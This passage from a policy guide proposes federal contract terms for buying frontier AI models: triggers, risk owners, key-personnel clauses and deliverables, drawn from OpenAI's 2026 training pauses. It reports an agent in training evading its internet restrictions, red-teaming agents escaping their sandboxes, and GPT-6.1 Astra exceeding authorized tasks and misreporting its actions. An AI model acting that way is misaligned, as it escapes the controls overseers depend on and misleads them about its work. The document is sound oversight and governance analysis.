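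| Decision | Stated beforehand | Decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, announced August 18 | A halt to development at the Critical level, which OpenAI had not yet assigned to Astra | The length, and which training stopped |
| Largest planned training run, held until August 28 | The same halt | The hold on this run, the evidence needed and the restart date |
| September pause | A 30-minute rule for pausing a flagged activity | The extension to all of the most capable models, and the conditions for resuming |
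| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | A general promise not to deploy highly capable models until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | The standard for staying within authorized tasks, and the decision to shelve |

The framework gave an action and an end condition for Critical models, but it set no deadline and left "further development" undefined in that entry. Read literally, the end condition required OpenAI only to *specify* safeguards, so a finished document could end the halt before anyone had installed them. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this, since the framework elsewhere required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development, but a contract that copied only the Critical entry would still allow it.

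In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the length of the pause but no start or end date. The largest run would wait until smaller ones had produced "more evidence of alignment," but OpenAI did not say how much. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that the pause did not cover all research, all training or customer products.

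OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities seemed to outstrip safety. In September OpenAI similarly promised to "respond appropriately" to unacceptable risks, and described the August pause as putting that commitment into action. A two-day pause would also have fit the commitment, and perhaps so would better monitoring with no pause.

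By September OpenAI had published a more precise rule. If its monitoring system flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm was false. Otherwise they were "expected to pause the activity." On September 20 an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, they missed the deadline by about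 two hours.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI has since built a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Those 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the instruction. A contract deadline should therefore run from a logged event, such as an alert or a test score, rather than from the contractor's decision to act.

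After stopping the run, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming (attacking its own defenses). These conditions were clearer than the August ones, though OpenAI wrote them after the incident. The red-teaming condition required only that the red-teaming take place, whatever it found. The attacking agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming on October 1, but a less careful company could have met the written condition without fixing them.

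OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident on September 20, although it decided on the wider pause only afterward. It disclosed the restart on October 23. Outsiders had little way to check the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's fixes for those weaknesses.

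The decision to shelve the release relied on the least defined of the four standards. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar," but gives no figure for the bar. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star," and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

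OpenAI chose caution in all four cases, at some commercial cost, which is a fair point in favor of trusting developers' discretion. That same August, however, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Each company may have been right about its own models, but a customer would have had trouble predicting either decision from the published policies, and could not have confirmed OpenAI's training pauses from the company's own account.

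### A graded list of responses

An agency can check a response much more easily if the response changes the service the agency uses. The list runs roughly from the mildest response to the most severe.

| Response | What the contracting officer can observe | What rests on the contractor's word |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | When it arrived, and whether it covers the required points | Whether it is accurate, and when the contractor learned of the problem |
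| Added safeguards | Whether test requests from an agency account get through | Whether hidden safeguards, such as misuse monitoring, are working |
| Withholding a new version | Which version name the service shows | Whether the model behind that name has changed |
| Restricted access | Whether a user removed from the list can still log in | Who else can use the model, inside the developer or at other customers |
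| Return to the previous version | The version name, and answers to a saved set of questions | Whether it is exactly the same model as before |
| Suspension | Whether every agency account fails to connect | Whether the contractor has stopped processing agency data |

Giving notice takes little effort, but an agency can't assume it will receive it. When OpenAI decided in August to delay Astra, it "voluntarily informed the administration," a White House official told Axios. An agency buying access to the model would need a contract term to be sure of receiving the same notice.

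Added safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new internal monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what it monitored, so the contract should state that the price includes any safeguard a trigger requires. Safeguards can also interrupt ordinary work. If OpenAI's misalignment monitor pauses an Astra task, a ChatGPT user may be asked to review the action, while a task running through the API, the connection that other software uses, stops. Agency staff might not know whether a safeguard or a fault stopped the task, so the contractor should record the reason in the log.

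Withholding a version and restricting access both have recent precedents. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone and initially limited the first Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. An agency can ask for similar measures on a smaller scale, such as limiting a version to 25 named employees while the developer investigates.

Returning to the previous version isn't always safer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 percent. An agency that went back from Astra to Sol would get a less capable model that was also easier to misuse, so the contract should apply the nine safeguards to the older version too. The developer also has to keep that version available, which may be expensive for a single customer. The invented contract requires this for 120 days, long enough to cover the new version's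 first quarterly test.

Suspension is the easiest response to verify and the most disruptive. Under the GSA clause, the government may stop using a model at any time, but an officer who hasn't heard about a dangerous test result has no reason to do so. Requiring the contractor to suspend access addresses this problem.

### Three common escape terms

Developers often reserve the right to work out safeguards later, for the good technical reason that nobody can list every safeguard needed against an ability that no model yet has. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified its Critical safeguards, but it promised to halt development until it had. Google's 2024 framework was looser and, as Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment explains, left safeguards to be chosen case by case. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would put deployment or development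 on hold "or implement additional protocols," such as more precise tests. Google could therefore have responded to a worrying test result by running another test, although it also said that it would not deploy a model at a critical level without appropriate safeguards.

The contract can give the developer time to invent a safeguard, as long as the restriction stays in place while it does so. A hypothetical clause reads: "The contractor may propose a safeguard that Attachment 1 does not list. The restriction continues until the outside firm reports that the version passes the required tests with that safeguard switched on. If the restriction lasts more than 60 days, the agency may end the contract."

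A second kind of escape term lets the developer relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI added one to its framework in April 2025, as the Greek news site Liberal.gr reported in *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025). OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. An outsider can easily check only the public acknowledgment, and OpenAI judges the other conditions itself.

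There are two arguments for such an exception. If an attacker can already use a rival's unprotected model, restricting this one may prevent little harm. Restraint also puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind.

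Both arguments are weaker for this contract. The agency's own system doesn't become safer when a rival releases a dangerous model, and withholding one version from one $12 million customer hardly affects the race between developers. But the agency might respond to a suspension by buying the rival's less protected model, which would be worse. An invented term could cover that case: "The contractor may request a waiver because of a competitor's release. The request shall name the competing model and include the outside firm's report that the model is publicly available and scores 12 or more on the cyber test. The nine safeguards remain active whether or not the contracting officer grants the waiver."

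The third escape term is executive override. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership may accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model advanced to the next stage, but said only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with that group. Executives should not be able to excuse the company from a duty it owes the agency, even though advisers can be wrong and someone must be able to decide when experts disagree.

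A bounded version, also invented, could read: "The contractor's management may order a stricter response but not a weaker one. If it rejects internal safety advice about a version supplied under this contract, the contractor shall deliver a one-page record of the advice, the decision and the reasons within 2 business days." The developer may object that its advisers will be less candid if a customer can read their advice, so the term requires a short record rather than the full correspondence.

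### Who may waive the response

The agency may sometimes need the model despite the risk, for example during a flood or a cyberattack. Only the contracting officer should be able to grant a waiver, but the officer will face pressure from staff whose program depends on the model, so it is sensible to also require the written agreement of an official outside that program, such as the agency's chief AI officer.

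The government can also lose rights by doing nothing. In *DeVito v. United States* (1969), a supplier missed a delivery date, and the government let it keep working for weeks before terminating the contract for default. The Court of Claims held that the government had waived the original date. A contract can provide that silence is not a waiver, but an officer who repeatedly ignores missed deadlines may still weaken the agency's position. A short signed waiver with an expiry date avoids most of that uncertainty.

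### A full if-then term

The invented term below combines these parts. If the outside firm records a 14 at noon on a Monday, the notice is due by noon on Tuesday, the block by noon on Wednesday and the access log by noon on Thursday. If the agency suspended payment at once, each day without service would cost the developer about $33,000, giving the developer a reason to hide bad results. The term therefore lets the developer keep its fee for the first 14 days. It also imposes a milder duty when the developer voluntarily reports a concern that the contract's test has not confirmed.

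1. Each of these events starts the clock for a version:
   - (a) The contractor or the outside firm records a score of 12 or more on the cyber test.
   - (b) A required run is missing or incomplete at its deadline, or the outside firm excludes it.
   - (c) The contractor states publicly or to any government that it cannot rule out its highest level of cyber risk for the version.
2. Within 24 hours after the event, the contractor shall send the contracting officer a notice giving the version, the event, its time and any score.
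3. If agency staff are not yet using the version, the contractor shall withhold it from them until the restriction ends under paragraph 6.
4. If agency staff are using the version, the contractor shall act within 48 hours after the event:
   - After event (a) or (b), it shall block every agency account from the version, including automated connections, and move those accounts to the latest earlier version that is not under restriction. If none is available, it shall suspend the service. It shall keep each replaced version available for 120 days, with the nine safeguards active.
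   - After event (c) alone, it shall limit the version to 25 users named by the contracting officer.
5. Within 72 hours after an event that requires action under paragraph 4, the contractor shall deliver the access log for every agency account. The contracting officer may test any account at any time.
6. The restriction ends when the contracting officer confirms in writing that the required evidence has arrived. The contracting officer shall confirm this within 2 business days after receiving it. The evidence is:
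   - After event (a) or (c), the outside firm's report that the version, with any added safeguards active, blocked at least 495 of 500 harmful requests the contractor had not seen, and attacked nothing outside its assignment in 50 staged tasks.
   - After event (a), the contractor may instead rely on the outside firm's report that the version scored below 12 on 40 new cyber tasks.
   - After event (b), complete logs of a replacement run at every required setting, with every score below 12.
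   - If more than one event has occurred, the evidence required for each.
7. The contractor keeps its fee for the first 14 days of a suspension and earns none for later days until service resumes. If any restriction lasts more than 60 days, the agency may end the contract and recover $1 million for each unused month.
8. A plan to develop a safeguard, a competitor's release or a decision by the contractor's management does not weaken these duties. The contractor may act sooner or more strictly. If its management rejects internal safety advice about the version, it shall deliver a one-page record of the advice, the decision and the reasons within 2 business days.
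9. Only the contracting officer may waive a duty in this term, with the written agreement of the agency's chief AI officer. The signed waiver shall name the duty, the version, the reason and an end date no more than 14 days away. The contracting officer may renew it once. A request based on a competitor's release shall include the outside firm's report that the competing model is publicly available and scores 12 or more on the cyber test. No waiver covers the nine safeguards. Silence, payment and continued use are not waivers.

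## Naming the person responsible for each risk

When a version in use scores 12 or more on the cyber test, somebody at the developer has to give the order to block the agency's access. The contracting officer should know in advance who that person is.

A risk owner is the named person who answers for a risk and has authority to act on it. In the invented contract, the owner of the cyber risk receives the officer's messages and can block the agency's access without anyone else's approval. The agency could not sue the owner for failing to act, because the contract binds the company rather than its employee, but the failure is easy to prove. If the officer wrote to the owner about a high score on Monday and the access log shows agency staff still using the version on Thursday, the officer does not have to find out which of the developer's departments had heard about the score.

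Naming an owner also helps to establish what the company knew. Under the GSA clause, the duty to report a violation begins with the contractor's "actual knowledge," and a large company can often argue that the employees who knew about the violation were not the ones whose knowledge counts. A contract can settle this by stating that the risk owner's knowledge counts as the contractor's.

A clear owner may also save time by settling doubts like those at OpenAI in September about whether to stop a training run.

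### Owner, tester and reviewer

The owner of a risk should not run the tests or review the decision afterward. An owner who also ran the cyber test could avoid an unpopular decision by finding a technical reason to exclude the run. If the owner reviewed the decision, they would be checking their own work.

In the hypothetical contract, the outside firm records the score and the risk owner blocks the version. Later, an internal auditor checks whether the owner received the score on time and did what the contract required. The auditor doesn't approve the block in advance, because that would delay it and make it unclear who decided. A small developer may not have enough staff to give every job to a different person, but the person who owns the cyber risk could still test for biological risk.

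### What the frameworks provide

Few developers had documented these roles when SaferAI scored their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median was 0 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for a similar role that they did not describe in detail, and the other eight scored zero.

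Microsoft did much better on a separate measure of risk ownership. It scored 75 percent, the highest of the twelve companies, because it explicitly gave named categories of senior executives authority over risks. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft again scored highest, but it got only 50 percent because it was unclear whether its auditors would examine AI risks or just check that staff had followed procedure.

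Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50 percent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Developers therefore tend to explain how they reach that decision without naming anyone responsible for a particular risk before then. They may still have such people, since the study covers only published documents. An agency that asks for a risk owner may be asking the developer to write down an arrangement it already has.

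Current policies give most of the power to a company's top leaders. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The policy's procedures contain no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two executives.

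At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI Foundation describes the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, as governing safety practices company-wide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in Europe. A regulator can use that to identify which company to sue, but a contracting officer with a dangerous test result needs a specific person to contact.

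Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with the less specific "appropriate governance function."

### Borrowing from key-personnel clauses

Federal agencies already require contractors to name people. A key-personnel clause lists individuals whose skills the agency is relying on, such as the chief engineer on a research project, and limits the contractor's freedom to replace them. In the Commerce Department's clause, *1352.237-75 Key personnel* (2010), each entry has a name and a position title. The contractor needs the contracting officer's consent before replacing anyone listed. It must request a permanent change at least 15 working days ahead and explain the circumstances. The replacement must have qualifications "equal to or exceeding" those of the person being replaced, unless the officer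 approves an exception.

Other departments handle sudden departures differently. The Transportation Department's clause, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, bars the contractor from removing anyone on the list until the officer approves in writing. The Energy Department's clause, in CustomsMobile's *952.215-70 Key personnel* (2024), also requires written approval but lets the contractor remove or suspend someone immediately to maintain standards of competence, conduct and integrity. The Energy approach suits a risk owner better, because an incompetent owner should not stay in charge while the contractor waits for approval.

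Agencies wrote these clauses for people who work on the contract, but a developer's head of cyber safety works for all its customers. A developer will not let a $12 million customer veto that appointment, and Tillipman would probably call such a veto control rather than governance. The contracting officer's consent should therefore cover only who acts as owner under this contract, and the grounds for refusal should be narrow. A fixed minimum for replacements also works better than the Commerce Department's standard, which requires every successor to be one of the world's leading specialists if the first owner happens to be one.

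An invented version for the $12 million contract reads:

1. For each risk in the register, the contractor shall assign one employee as risk owner and another as deputy. Each shall have at least five years' relevant experience. Neither shall run or score the tests for that risk.
2. Before agency staff first use the model, the contractor shall deliver their names and contact details, and a delegation signed by its chief executive. The delegation shall allow the owner, or the deputy in the owner's absence, to take every action in the register without further approval.
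3. The contractor shall obtain the contracting officer's consent before a permanent substitution, and shall request it at least 15 working days in advance. The contracting officer may refuse only if the substitute lacks the required experience or authority.
4. If an owner leaves or stops work without that notice, the deputy takes over immediately. The contractor shall notify the contracting officer within 1 business day and propose a qualified successor within the replacement period.
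5. If both posts are vacant, the chief executive is the risk owner.
6. A message to the owner or deputy is notice to the contractor, and whatever either of them knows about the risk, the contractor knows. Their absence does not extend any deadline.

Paragraph 2 asks for names after award because, in a competitive purchase, a bidder can run into problems if a key person named in its offer leaves before the agency chooses a winner. The Government Accountability Office decides protests from losing bidders, and some concern such departures. Ogletree, a law firm, explains that the decisions depend on whether the bidder knew the person had become unavailable. A bidder that knows and doesn't tell the agency risks a protest, while one that asks to substitute somebody else may be refused. Asking only for job titles in the offer mostly avoids the problem.

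### A specimen risk register

The register for the invented contract fits on a page. Its job titles are also invented, and a real register should use the developer's own.

| Risk | Owner | Deputy | Authority | Contact deadline | Replacement period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps with a cyberattack | Head of cyber safety | Cyber policy lead | Withhold a new version from the agency, or block one in use | 4 hours | 20 business days |
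| The model helps with a biological or chemical weapon | Head of biosecurity | Biosecurity policy lead | Tighten the misuse filters, or block a version in use | 4 hours | 30 business days |
| Someone steals the model's weights | Chief information security officer | Head of infrastructure security | Cut off anyone's access to the weights of the agency's version, or suspend the service | 2 hours | 20 business days |
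| The model acts outside its assignment | Head of alignment | Operations director | Stop any task running for the agency, or suspend the service | 1 hour | 20 business days |

The contact deadline runs from the officer's message, at any time of day. The owner or deputy has to reply with what they have done or will do, and an automatic receipt doesn't count. The deadline is shortest for a model acting outside its assignment because the harm may continue while the officer waits. OpenAI already claims round-the-clock incident response in its governance framework, so a one-hour deadline should be feasible for a large developer. The biosecurity post has a longer replacement period because fewer people are qualified for it.

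Some events involve two risks, such as when a model breaks into a system and also exposes its own weights. The owner of either risk can order a restriction, and neither owner can cancel the other's order.

### A committee, a powerless owner and a vacant post

If a developer names a committee as the owner, the committee has to meet before it can act, and if it does nothing, each member can say that another was handling the matter. A committee may well make better decisions than one person, and SaferAI gave G42 a score of 90 percent for its Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior officials. Naming the chair as the owner doesn't always solve these problems. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decisions the group needs, but the role is expected to rotate and the group only makes recommendations. The contract can let the owner consult a committee, provided that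 the deadline keeps running.

A risk owner without power is harder to detect, because their job title may sound impressive. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Under the framework, none of these leaders could stop a release unless the chief executive had delegated that decision, even though they seem like natural risk owners.

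The signed delegation solves this on paper, and a drill can show whether it works. The officer could pick a day in the first month and ask each owner to block one test account. The log would record how long it took, and the owner could state whether anyone else had to approve it. NVIDIA's framework includes regular safety drills, according to Stelling and colleagues. OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in its April 2025 framework, in favor of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming tests the safeguards but not whether a particular manager can give an order.

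Posts also fall vacant or change purpose. OpenAI's May framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the officials who can propose changes to it. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, relaying a Financial Times report, says OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team at the end of July. Its head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined in February and moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Either way, an agency that had named Scandinaro as a risk owner in March would have needed a new contact by August, less than halfway through a twelve-month contract. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left around the same time, so a contract that named Heidecke as deputy might have lost both people within weeks.

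If a post is vacant, paragraph 5 of the invented term makes the chief executive the owner of the risk. Few chief executives will want to answer a contracting officer's messages within the hour, so the company has a good reason to fill the posts.

### Scapegoats, harassment and confidential names

The main objection to naming individuals is that they may be blamed for decisions they did not control. A head of cyber safety might ask for ten more engineers, get two, and then take the blame for the resulting failure. Fear of blame could also make risk owners too cautious, leading them to unnecessarily block services the agency needs.

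Objective triggers reduce both problems. An owner who blocks a version that scored 14 has done what the contract requires, and one who leaves a version in use after it scored 11 can cite the written threshold. If management rejects the owner's safety advice, the one-page record that the response term requires shows who made the decision. The contract can also state that the owner is not personally liable for the contractor's breach, but it cannot protect someone who knowingly lies to the government, which is a crime.

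Harassment is a more serious concern for people whose names are not already public. Work on dangerous capabilities attracts attention from activists, criminals and foreign intelligence services, and anyone can request a federal contract under the Freedom of Information Act. The act has an exemption for personal privacy, but when a request arrives, the agency has to decide whether the exemption applies.

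It is better to put the office in the contract and the name in a confidential annex, with the same notice of any change. Listing only offices works until the company reorganizes, and it lets the developer change the person in an office without telling anyone. Developers should find the annex acceptable, since Anthropic already lists personal privacy among its reasons for redacting published risk reports.

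Confidentiality would make it hard for journalists and members of Congress to find out who had failed to act. But the contracting officer can still enforce the contract, and the most senior owners will often be public figures anyway. The annex should go to at least two other agency employees, including someone on the security desk at night. Otherwise, an owner could be ready to answer within the hour, but nobody on duty at the agency would know the number to call.

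## Specifying the documents to be delivered

The invented contract now requires test scores, settings files, access logs, marked-up comparisons, a risk register and several kinds of notice, each in a different clause. To find out what is overdue, a contracting officer would have to reread the whole contract. The drafter can fix this by putting every document on one list, with its due date and recipients, and writing a separate sheet that sets out what each document must contain. Defense agencies have long ordered documents this way, and a civilian agency can use the method without adopting all the rules that go with it.

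### How defense contracts order documents

The Department of Defense lists the documents a contractor must deliver on DD Form 1423, whose current edition is the *Contract Data Requirements List* (2024). "Data" here means any recorded information the contractor must deliver, including management reports. Each entry specifies one document, its due date, its recipients and whether the government must approve a draft. *215.470 Estimated data prices* (2025), in the defense supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (DFARS), requires contracting officers to include the form in the solicitation whenever a contract will call for data. Bidders can therefore see which documents are required, and price them, before they sign.

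A data item description is a sheet that defines a document's content, format and intended use, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *DIDs*. The Department of Defense keeps approved descriptions for documents it orders repeatedly. A drafter may strike out parts of an approved description but may not add to it, according to the department's manual on ordering data, *DoD 5010.12-M* (1993). The department can approve a one-time description for a document that only one contract needs, and an evaluation report on a frontier model would probably need one.

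Both papers depend on the contract paragraph that orders the work, and the form has a block for citing it. If Attachment 1 told the developer to run the cyber test but the form didn't list the report, the developer could run the test properly and withhold the results. Under the defense rules, a contractor has to deliver only the data listed on the form and whatever the standard clauses call for. If the form listed a report but no paragraph required a test, the developer could write up whatever testing it had done.

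The manual also warns against ordering too much data, because unneeded data can be "costly and useless." A defense agency buying at $12 million would have to submit its list to a formal review board, since only contracts under $5 million may skip that step. The board checks that somebody will use each item. The manual recommends showing industry a draft of the list, which seems especially sensible here because the developer, unlike the agency, knows which logs its systems already produce.

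### One entry, filled in

The table shows an invented entry for the evaluation report in the $12 million contract. The agency uses the defense form's blocks and codes for convenience.

| Block | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Item number | A002 | How both sides refer to the report |
| 2 and 3. Title and subtitle | Model evaluation report, cyber test | Which document this is |
| 4. Authority | One-time description 2, attached | What the report must contain |
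| 5. Contract reference | Attachment 1, paragraph 4 | Which duty produces the report |
| 6. Requiring office | Agency AI security office | Who checks that the report is adequate |
| 7. Inspection and acceptance | DD | The agency inspects and accepts the report after it arrives |
| 8. Approval code | N/A | The contractor submits no draft for approval |
| 9. Distribution statement | See block 16 | Who may pass on copies |
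| 10. Frequency | ASGEN (as generated) | One report for each required test |
| 11. As-of date | Date of the last run | Where the evidence stops |
| 12. First submission | 10 days before agency staff first use the model | The first deadline |
| 13. Later submissions | 10 days before agency staff can use each new version, and the seventh day of each quarter | Every later deadline |
| 14 and 15. Recipients and total | Contracting officer, AI security office and outside testing firm, one copy each; total 3 | Who can say whether it arrived |
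| 16. Remarks | Electronic copy with searchable logs. "As generated" means the dates in blocks 12 and 13. Redaction and sharing follow Exhibit B. | Anything the codes leave open |
| 17. Price group | II | Why the report costs extra |
| 18. Estimated price | $60,000 for the year | How much of the contract price the reports account for |

Two of the codes are easy to get wrong. An "A" in block 8 means that the government must approve a draft before the contractor issues the final document. That suits a risk register, which both sides have to work with, but an officer who had approved a draft evaluation report might later struggle to dispute its findings. In block 7, a hurried drafter might choose "LT," for letter of transmittal, which only records that a document arrived. The manual rules out that code where the government needs to inspect the contents, so it suits a short notice better than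 a test report.

The price groups classify documents by how much extra work the government's requirements cause. Group IV covers documents the contractor produces anyway, such as a published framework, and normally costs nothing. Group II covers documents that are essential to the work but need more depth or a different format for the government. The estimate excludes any charge for rights to use the data, and DFARS PGI's *PGI 215.470 Estimated data prices* (2025), the guidance accompanying the rule, cautions that bidders' estimates can differ because their accounting differs. A low figure in block 18 therefore doesn't prove that a report will lack detail.

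A civilian agency could keep the same information in a spreadsheet. ICTworks' *USTDA Wrote the AI RFP Clause that Government Should Copy* (2026) describes a solicitation under which the US Trade and Development Agency will log its approvals of contractors' own AI use in the contract's deliverables tracker and has 10 business days to answer each request. Whatever the format, the drafter should add the list to the sentence that makes Attachments 1 and 2 part of the schedule, because the developer's license terms might otherwise override it.

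### What the evaluation report must contain

Block 4 points to the description, where most of the drafting effort should go. An invented version for the cyber test reads:

1. The exact identifier of the model version, and the tools and default settings supplied with it.
2. The version of the test, and any departure from its instructions.
3. Every run started at each effort setting, including runs that crashed or that somebody stopped, with dates and the reason each incomplete run ended.
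4. The result of all 40 tasks in each complete run, and each run's total.
5. Every task the model solved by attacking the test system.
6. Every run the contractor thinks the outside firm should exclude, and why.
7. The names of the people who ran and scored the test, and their employer.
8. The complete logs. The contractor shall keep the model's full written reasoning and copies of the test machines for three years, and shall deliver them within 5 business days after a request.

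Item 3 prevents selective reporting. Suppose the developer ran the test five times at one setting and the version scored 9, 10, 13, 11 and 8. The developer could truthfully report an average of 10.2, or that the version stayed below the threshold in four of five runs. The score of 13 still fires the trigger, because the contract uses the highest score from a complete run. If the report left out the number of runs, the officer would have no reason to ask about a missing one.

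The request right in item 8 resembles a defense contracting technique called deferred ordering. A deferred ordering clause gives the government up to three years after it accepts the last item to order data generated during the work, and the government pays only for converting, copying and delivering that data. This saves the agency from storing material it may never read. It works only if the developer has kept the material, so the contract has to require that as well.

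The developer may already publish much of this in a system card, the report that usually accompanies a new model. The defense manual states a preference for the contractor's own format where format doesn't affect the data's usefulness. The agency could accept the system card along with a one-page index showing where each of the eight items appears and a supplement for anything missing.

### The other framework documents

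The remaining documents need less detail. All the terms in this table are invented too, and they assume the duties already in Attachment 1.

| Document | What makes it due | Minimum contents | Detail that allows a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and change log | Signing, then each revision; a signed "no change" statement in any quarter without one | Full text, version and date; old wording, new wording, reason and approver for each change | A digital fingerprint of each file |
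| Safeguard evidence | First use of each version, then every quarter | Settings of the nine safeguards; results for all 500 harmful requests | Attempts per request, and every request that got through |
| Risk register | First use of the model, then any change of owner or authority | The entries already described for each risk | Signed delegations with their dates |
| Incident notice | Discovery that one of the developer's models gained unauthorized access to an outside system | Model, time and manner of discovery, systems reached, any agency data affected, what remains unknown | The number and time of the alert or report that revealed it |
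| Model-change notice | A planned change to the weights, tools or default settings | Old and new identifiers, what changes, safeguards affected, tests repeated | Both versions' answers to a saved set of questions |
| Trigger decision record | Every required test, and every event that starts a restriction | Event, time, score, threshold, action, who ordered it and when it took effect | Matching entries in the access log |

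A change log is useful only if it includes the wording of each change. An entry such as "clarified our cyber thresholds" could describe a lower threshold or a higher one. A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. An agency that records the code on delivery can later prove which text it received.

Safeguard test results need to include the number of attempts per request, because attackers try more than once. If a harmful request gets past the filters one time in twenty and each try is independent, a single attempt will usually be blocked, but someone who tries ten times has about a 40 percent chance of getting through at least once. Without the number of attempts, two developers could both report blocking 490 of 500 requests when one had sent each request once and the other had sent each ten times.

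A developer knows very little in the first hours after an incident, so a contract that demanded a full account at once would give it a reason to delay reporting. The drafter can instead ask for a short notice on a deadline like the 72 hours in the GSA clause, and for a full report 15 days later that covers the cause, the repair and every item the notice left blank. The developer should be allowed to answer "not yet known" in the notice, but in the report only if it explains what it has tried.

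The developer should write a trigger decision record for every evaluation, even when the score is below the trigger of 12. If it wrote one only for scores of 12 or more, a missing record could mean either that the model was safe or that the developer missed a test. A line at the front of the evaluation report is enough for a score below 12. If the score is 12 or more, the developer should deliver the record with the access log 72 hours after the event, and add the evidence for lifting the restriction when it has it.

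### The closest federal models

Federal agencies already request documents about AI models, but under rules written for another purpose. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, sets out what agencies should request when they buy a large language model. It covers truthfulness and ideological neutrality rather than catastrophic risk, and it does not require developers to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

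The memorandum has two levels of documentation. At the minimum level, an agency must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often includes a summary of training, the known risks and some test scores
- resources for end users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency may ask for more if its planned use of the model calls for it. This enhanced level covers activities before and after training, results of model evaluations, controls the agency can operate itself, and changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model. Some items are close to what a framework covers, such as the kinds of output the safety filters restrict and how the developer uses red-teaming. But this red-teaming looks for bias, and Vought wants extra requests limited to matters directly relevant to the two principles.

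The contract clause attached to the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a change-notice duty, which is probably the closest that current federal practice comes to requiring a framework document. The contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content moderation that are "reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality, or safety of outputs." The agency can also ask for a description of the adversarial testing done before deployment.

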